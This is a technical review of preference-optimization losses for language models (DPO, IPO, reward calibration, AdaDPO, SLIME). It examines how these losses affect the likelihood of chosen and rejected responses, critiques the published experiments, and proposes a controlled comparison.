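"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the average chosen log-ratio fell, the win rate first rose and then dropped. When the constraint on drift from the reference model was weak, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the training data. The paper concludes that some fall in likelihood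 is necessary for improvement under this pipeline.

Under the same assumption, the first rejected-detached update is zero on average, because all pairs start with equal weight and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the reference model's own samples. Training therefore stays where it started. In the two-answer example, a reference model that gives A 70% of the probability stays at 70%, while DPO moves the odds of A to about 11,000 to 1. Real fine-tuning never fits this well, but the closer the fit, the less a rejected-detached stage can add.

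A fall in likelihood can also be right for an individual response. Under Kim and colleagues' theorem, DPO raises a response's likelihood when its true win rate exceeds the rate the policy implies. By the same logic, a response that beat one bad alternative but would lose most other comparisons should become less likely.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured likelihood and output quality in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each and used a reward model to score answers to 433 prompts. The best checkpoints lay in the middle of the range, with neither the highest chosen likelihood nor the widest gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation between chosen likelihood and win probability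 with about 25% less error than a straight line.

Models that assigned higher likelihood to the chosen responses answered factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA more accurately, while those that assigned lower likelihood produced more varied text, which was associated with higher win probabilities early in training. A designer who wants factual recall therefore has more reason to keep the chosen responses' likelihood from falling than one who wants good open-ended writing.

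Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the fall in likelihood had gone too far. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens rose at first and later declined, often at about the point where win probability peaked. They interpreted the decline as other tokens overtaking those of the chosen response, which fits the squeezing effect. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens fell and the output became more random.

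Most of these comparisons vary β and the length of training, which change the model's overall drift as well as the chosen likelihood, so the drift could be causing the curve. One experiment comes closer to an intervention by adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses to DPO at several strengths. Performance barely changed when the added loss barely changed the likelihood, and when the loss did raise the likelihood, performance could still be worse.

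Preventing the chosen response's likelihood from declining may not preserve a model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines a length-normalized version of DPO with a supervised term that largely prevents this decline. The trained models still lost capability on tasks the training did not target.

### Two incentives and a band

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, provide the closest published test of a partial stop-gradient. They begin with a decomposition that covers any loss L built from the two log-probabilities. Its update is

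d_w · w − d_l · l, with d_w = −∂L/∂log π_θ(y_w | x) and d_l = ∂L/∂log π_θ(y_l | x).

The two scalars, d_w for the chosen response and d_l for the rejected one, are called incentives. In DPO both equal the shared weight. CPO adds a supervised term on the chosen response, which makes d_w larger. In DIL-BCE, a loss derived from estimating probability ratios, each incentive depends only on its own response, with d_w = σ(−r_w) and d_l = σ(r_l), where r_w and r_l are the log-ratios.

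If ρ is the cosine of the angle between w and l, and ρ is positive, a small step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one when

ρ‖l‖/‖w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖l‖/(ρ‖w‖).

Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. It is the range derived earlier for the partial stop-gradient, with d_w/d_l in place of 1/λ. Both responses lose probability when this ratio is below the band, and both gain when it is above. Detaching the rejected response makes the ratio infinite and detaching the chosen one makes it zero, so neither one-sided design can fall inside the band when ρ is positive.

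On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the band is ‖l‖/‖w‖, the point with the most room for error on either side. Their method, reward calibration, steers training towards it by replacing the two log-probabilities with

α · log π_θ(y_w | x) + (1 − α) · sg(log π_θ(y_w | x))

and

(1/α) · log π_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − 1/α) · sg(log π_θ(y_l | x)).

For DPO, α is √(‖l‖/‖w‖). The loss keeps its value, as with any partial stop-gradient, but the gradients become αw and l/α. These have equal length, as Yuan and colleagues also suggested, so a single step cannot lower the chosen response's likelihood. In the earlier example with ‖w‖² = 1, ‖l‖² = 4 and w·l = 1.5, the band runs from 1.5 to 2.67, and DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it. Calibration raises the ratio to 2. The chosen response then gains 0.35 and the rejected one loses 0.71, whereas DPO lowered them by 0.5 and 2.5.

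Unlike the partial stop-gradient described earlier, calibration strengthens the shorter gradient as well as weakening the longer one. The code estimates gradient lengths using only the layers nearest the output and smooths them over recent steps, so the guarantee for a single pair holds only approximately.

### Results with reward calibration

Chen and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives Pythia-2.8B's average scores on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. SimPO is a loss that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens, and DDRO is a loss based on probability ratios.

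| Loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| IPO | 26.70 | 28.98 |
| SimPO | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| CPO | 29.17 | 29.53 |
| DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |

Without calibration, DPO, IPO and SimPO often lowered the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses, and calibration raised their scores by about two points. This supports protecting the chosen response. But a ratio inside the band did not always go with a higher score. CPO tended to raise both likelihoods, as fully detaching the rejected response should, and it scored higher than calibrated DPO even without calibration. Uncalibrated DDRO had the highest score in the table even though its ratio was visibly outside the band, and calibration lowered its score.

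The best evidence about generated text comes from the same model. On AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, calibrated DPO won 70.56% of comparisons against the baseline. Calibrated DIL-BCE, whose likelihoods were already well behaved, won only 51.43%. However, all losses used the same learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is over 300 times the rate for Mistral-7B. Uncalibrated DPO may have needed a lower rate.

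The largest gain reported for DPO, from 24.26 to 36.44 on Mistral-7B, is weak evidence that calibration helps. Mistral scored 36.13 before preference training, and after two epochs of DPO it scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. The gain is large because the uncalibrated one-epoch run failed for some reason. That run's scores on three benchmarks exactly match those of an uncalibrated DDRO run, which could happen if both models gave a fixed answer to every question. But the DPO run still scored a normal 37.60 on the mathematics test GSM8K, where the DDRO run scored zero. A technical fault explains this pattern at least as well as displacement does.

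On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO's chosen likelihood fell only gradually, calibration raised DPO's average score from 44.80 to 45.28. For the other losses, the change in average score ranged from −0.05 to +1.33. Several individual benchmarks have standard errors of 1 to 3 points, so most of these differences could be noise.

### AdaDPO

*AdaDPO* builds on Feng and colleagues' argument that the DPO loss is more sensitive to the rejected probability than to the chosen one. It multiplies the chosen log-ratio by a detached coefficient k:

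L = −log σ(β[k · r_w − r_l]), with k = sg(exp(r_w/n_w − r_l/n_l)),

where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens and the code caps k at 2. Without the division by length, k would make the derivatives with respect to the two probability ratios exactly equal in magnitude. In the gradient with respect to the parameters, where that imbalance does not exist, a k above 1 favours the chosen response.

Because k multiplies the log-ratio, it also changes the shared weight. With log-ratios of +10 for the chosen response and −20 for the rejected one, 200 tokens in each response and β = 0.1, k is 1.16. The value inside σ then rises from 3 to 3.16, and the weight drops from 0.047 to 0.041. The push on the chosen response stays at 0.047, while the push on the rejected one falls by 14%. The method is meant to amplify the chosen gradient, but in this case it only weakens the rejected one.

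The experiments trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. These are the best results:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.5 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 7.58 |
| DPO | 46.4 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 8.01 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.5 | 8.03 |

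AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations but the higher raw win rate in only 9. Its advantage seems to come partly from shorter answers, which it gave in 12 combinations. Its best raw win rate was 1.6 points higher, which is less than the standard error of 1.8, and it scored lower on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries.

The cap on the coefficient affects performance more than the theory behind the coefficient does. At β = 0.01, the best length-controlled win rate was 44.2 with the cap at 2, 40.5 at 2.5, 38.4 at 5 and 34.9 at 10. Performance fell as the cap was loosened, even though a looser cap lets the coefficient come closer to what the theory calls for. *AdaDPO* describes the range from 1.5 to 2.5 as robust, but the drop of 3.7 points between 2 and 2.5 is about twice the method's best lead over DPO. The training plots show reward margins and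 ranking accuracy but not chosen likelihood, so the study cannot link a change in likelihood to a change in output.

### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and combine three losses without a stop-gradient. The first is a supervised loss that anchors the chosen response. The second penalizes low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens, and so pushes them up:

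0.1 · softplus(−log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − 1.25)^2.5, averaged over tokens, where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The third term in SLIME's loss separates the responses until the chosen one's average log-probability per token is 1.5 higher than the rejected one's, and then switches off. After that, the remaining gradients only raise likelihoods, including that of the rejected response. Even when both responses have the same average log-probability, the net gradient at the published settings raises the probability of rejected tokens that are below about 0.016, so SLIME reverses the rejected gradient for unlikely tokens rather than just weakening it.

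They first fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback, then ran preference training on the rest:

| Model | MT-Bench: fine-tuned / DPO / SLIME | Arena-Hard: fine-tuned / DPO / SLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.56 / 4.92 / 5.49 | 7.5 / 11.1 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 / 5.30 / 5.93 | 32.1 / 39.0 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.71 / 5.15 / 6.15 | 7.6 / 11.8 / 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest on MT-Bench for all three models. The Arena-Hard scores differed by no more than about one and a half points, and each has an error margin of one to two points.

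Afanasyev and Iov removed one part of the method at a time on Gemma. Without the anchor, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Without the penalty on unlikely rejected tokens, it fell to 5.74. But changing the penalty's exponent from 2.5 to 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 gave 5.70, 5.86, 5.76 and 5.66, so at those exponents the penalty made almost no difference. The ablation is therefore fair evidence for strengthening the chosen gradient and very weak evidence for protecting rejected tokens. Afanasyev and Iov also treat SimPO's low scores as evidence that it "unlearned" good responses, but this assumes a link between likelihood and quality that they would have to measure likelihood to establish.

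### What else changed in these experiments

None of these comparisons adds only a stop-gradient. AdaDPO changes the value inside σ, and SLIME adds two losses that keep acting after the preference loss stops. Reward calibration keeps the loss value but strengthens one gradient. The published TDPO2 comparison has a similar problem because it changes a coefficient along with the stop-gradient.

The optimizer adds a less obvious difference, because Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged, and removing half of the DPO gradient does not halve the step.

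In the earlier decomposition w = c + u and l = c + v, with ‖c‖² = 9 and u and v of length 1, a plain gradient step widens the gap by 2 under DPO and by 1 with the rejected response detached. If the optimizer makes both steps equally long, as Adam roughly does, the gap widens by 1.41 and 0.32 per unit of step length. Detaching then separates the pair less than a quarter as fast at the same learning rate, because most of the step goes into the text the responses share. A learning rate that suits DPO can therefore be much too low for the detached design to learn the preference, or too high for the shared text.

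Adam also weakens the brake in the shared weight. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, its running estimates shrink too, and the steps grow back towards their former size. Only the differences in weight between pairs last. (In a run of a few hundred steps, the usual settings adapt slowly, so some of the brake remains.)

Tuning alone can make one method outperform another. Afanasyev and Iov fixed β at 0.1 for DPO, while their final exponent is the one that scored best on the same benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate per model for every loss. *AdaDPO* is the exception. It used equal tuning grids for both methods and found small and mixed differences. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a consistent result by Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed ordinary DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance test stricter to account for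 the number of comparisons.

Small differences in win rate are hard to detect with few prompts. An evaluation needs nearly 800 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. AlpacaEval 2 has 805, but MT-Bench has 80 and the pairwise evaluation of Gate-DPO used 30.

### A decisive experiment

A clean test would use one code base in which a run differs from DPO only in how much gradient each log-probability passes back. Four basic arms would cover every combination of attaching or detaching the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The arm with both detached should reproduce the reference model, which checks the code. Weight decay must be off because it would change the parameters even without a gradient from the loss. Three partial arms would pass back 50% of the rejected gradient, 90% of the rejected gradient, or 50% of the chosen gradient. Reward calibration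 would be an eighth arm. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would be a control that also lacks the shared weight.

Each arm needs its own search over learning rate and β, with the same number of trials. The researchers should choose each arm's best settings by the judged quality of its text on validation prompts, since choosing by likelihood would favour the detached arms. They should then repeat those settings with several random seeds and compare the arms at equal KL divergence from the reference model, because output quality varies with that divergence under any of the losses.

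The data should include a fixed preference set and pairs that the current policy generates. A third condition would keep the chosen responses fixed and sample only the rejected ones, since the two-answer calculations gave very different resting points for that case. Starting from two reference models, one fine-tuned on the chosen responses and one not, would also help.

Measurements should cover the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, on training pairs and on held-out ones. Histograms are better than averages, which can hide a minority of pairs whose log-probabilities fall a long way. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* uses histograms to show that the chosen log-ratios under DPO shift further down as training continues. Researchers cannot sum the probability of all other texts, but they can sample from the model and classify the outputs,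 track the entropy and total probability of the top ten tokens, and score sensible alternatives separately from nonsense.

Evaluations should include held-out preference accuracy, but it cannot replace judging the text that models generate. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found almost no relation between this accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. The final comparison needs around 800 prompts or more, blind judgements by both people and models, a control for response length, and separate tests of factual accuracy.

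The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute. All of the eight arms except the both-detached check need tuning. With 16 settings for each of these seven arms and two kinds of data, that is 224 runs. Afanasyev and Iov report 30 GPU-hours per model of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the search would take about 6,700 GPU-hours, not counting the third data condition, the second reference model and the repeats.

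If the case for symmetry is right, DPO will match or beat every other arm in judged text quality at equal KL divergence, even where the likelihood of the chosen responses falls. Its lead over the rejected-detached arm should be largest on pairs that differ in a small detail, such as a wrong date. The rejected-detached arm should end up close to supervised fine-tuning and hardly improve on a reference model that already fits the chosen responses.

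If weakening the rejected gradient gives better models, a partial arm or reward calibration should win on fixed data, especially at small β, and should put less probability on bad alternatives. DPO-Shift's results suggest that the best arm would be nearer 90% than 50% at ordinary values of β. To support the stronger claim that the rejected gradient should be removed entirely, the fully detached arm would have to produce better text than both DPO and the partial arms. A rise in chosen likelihood alone would not be enough.

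The chosen-detached design should do badly on fixed pairs and on pairs drawn entirely from the policy. It is most likely to do well with fixed chosen and freshly sampled rejected responses, where it reached the Bradley–Terry solution in the two-answer calculation. In that condition, DPO and the rejected-detached design should nearly coincide at small β, because the gradients from freshly sampled rejected responses mostly cancel.

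A more sceptical prediction is that likelihood is a poor guide to quality over most of its range. If so, DPO and the partial arms would differ widely in chosen likelihood, but once each is tuned separately, judges would show little preference between their outputs.
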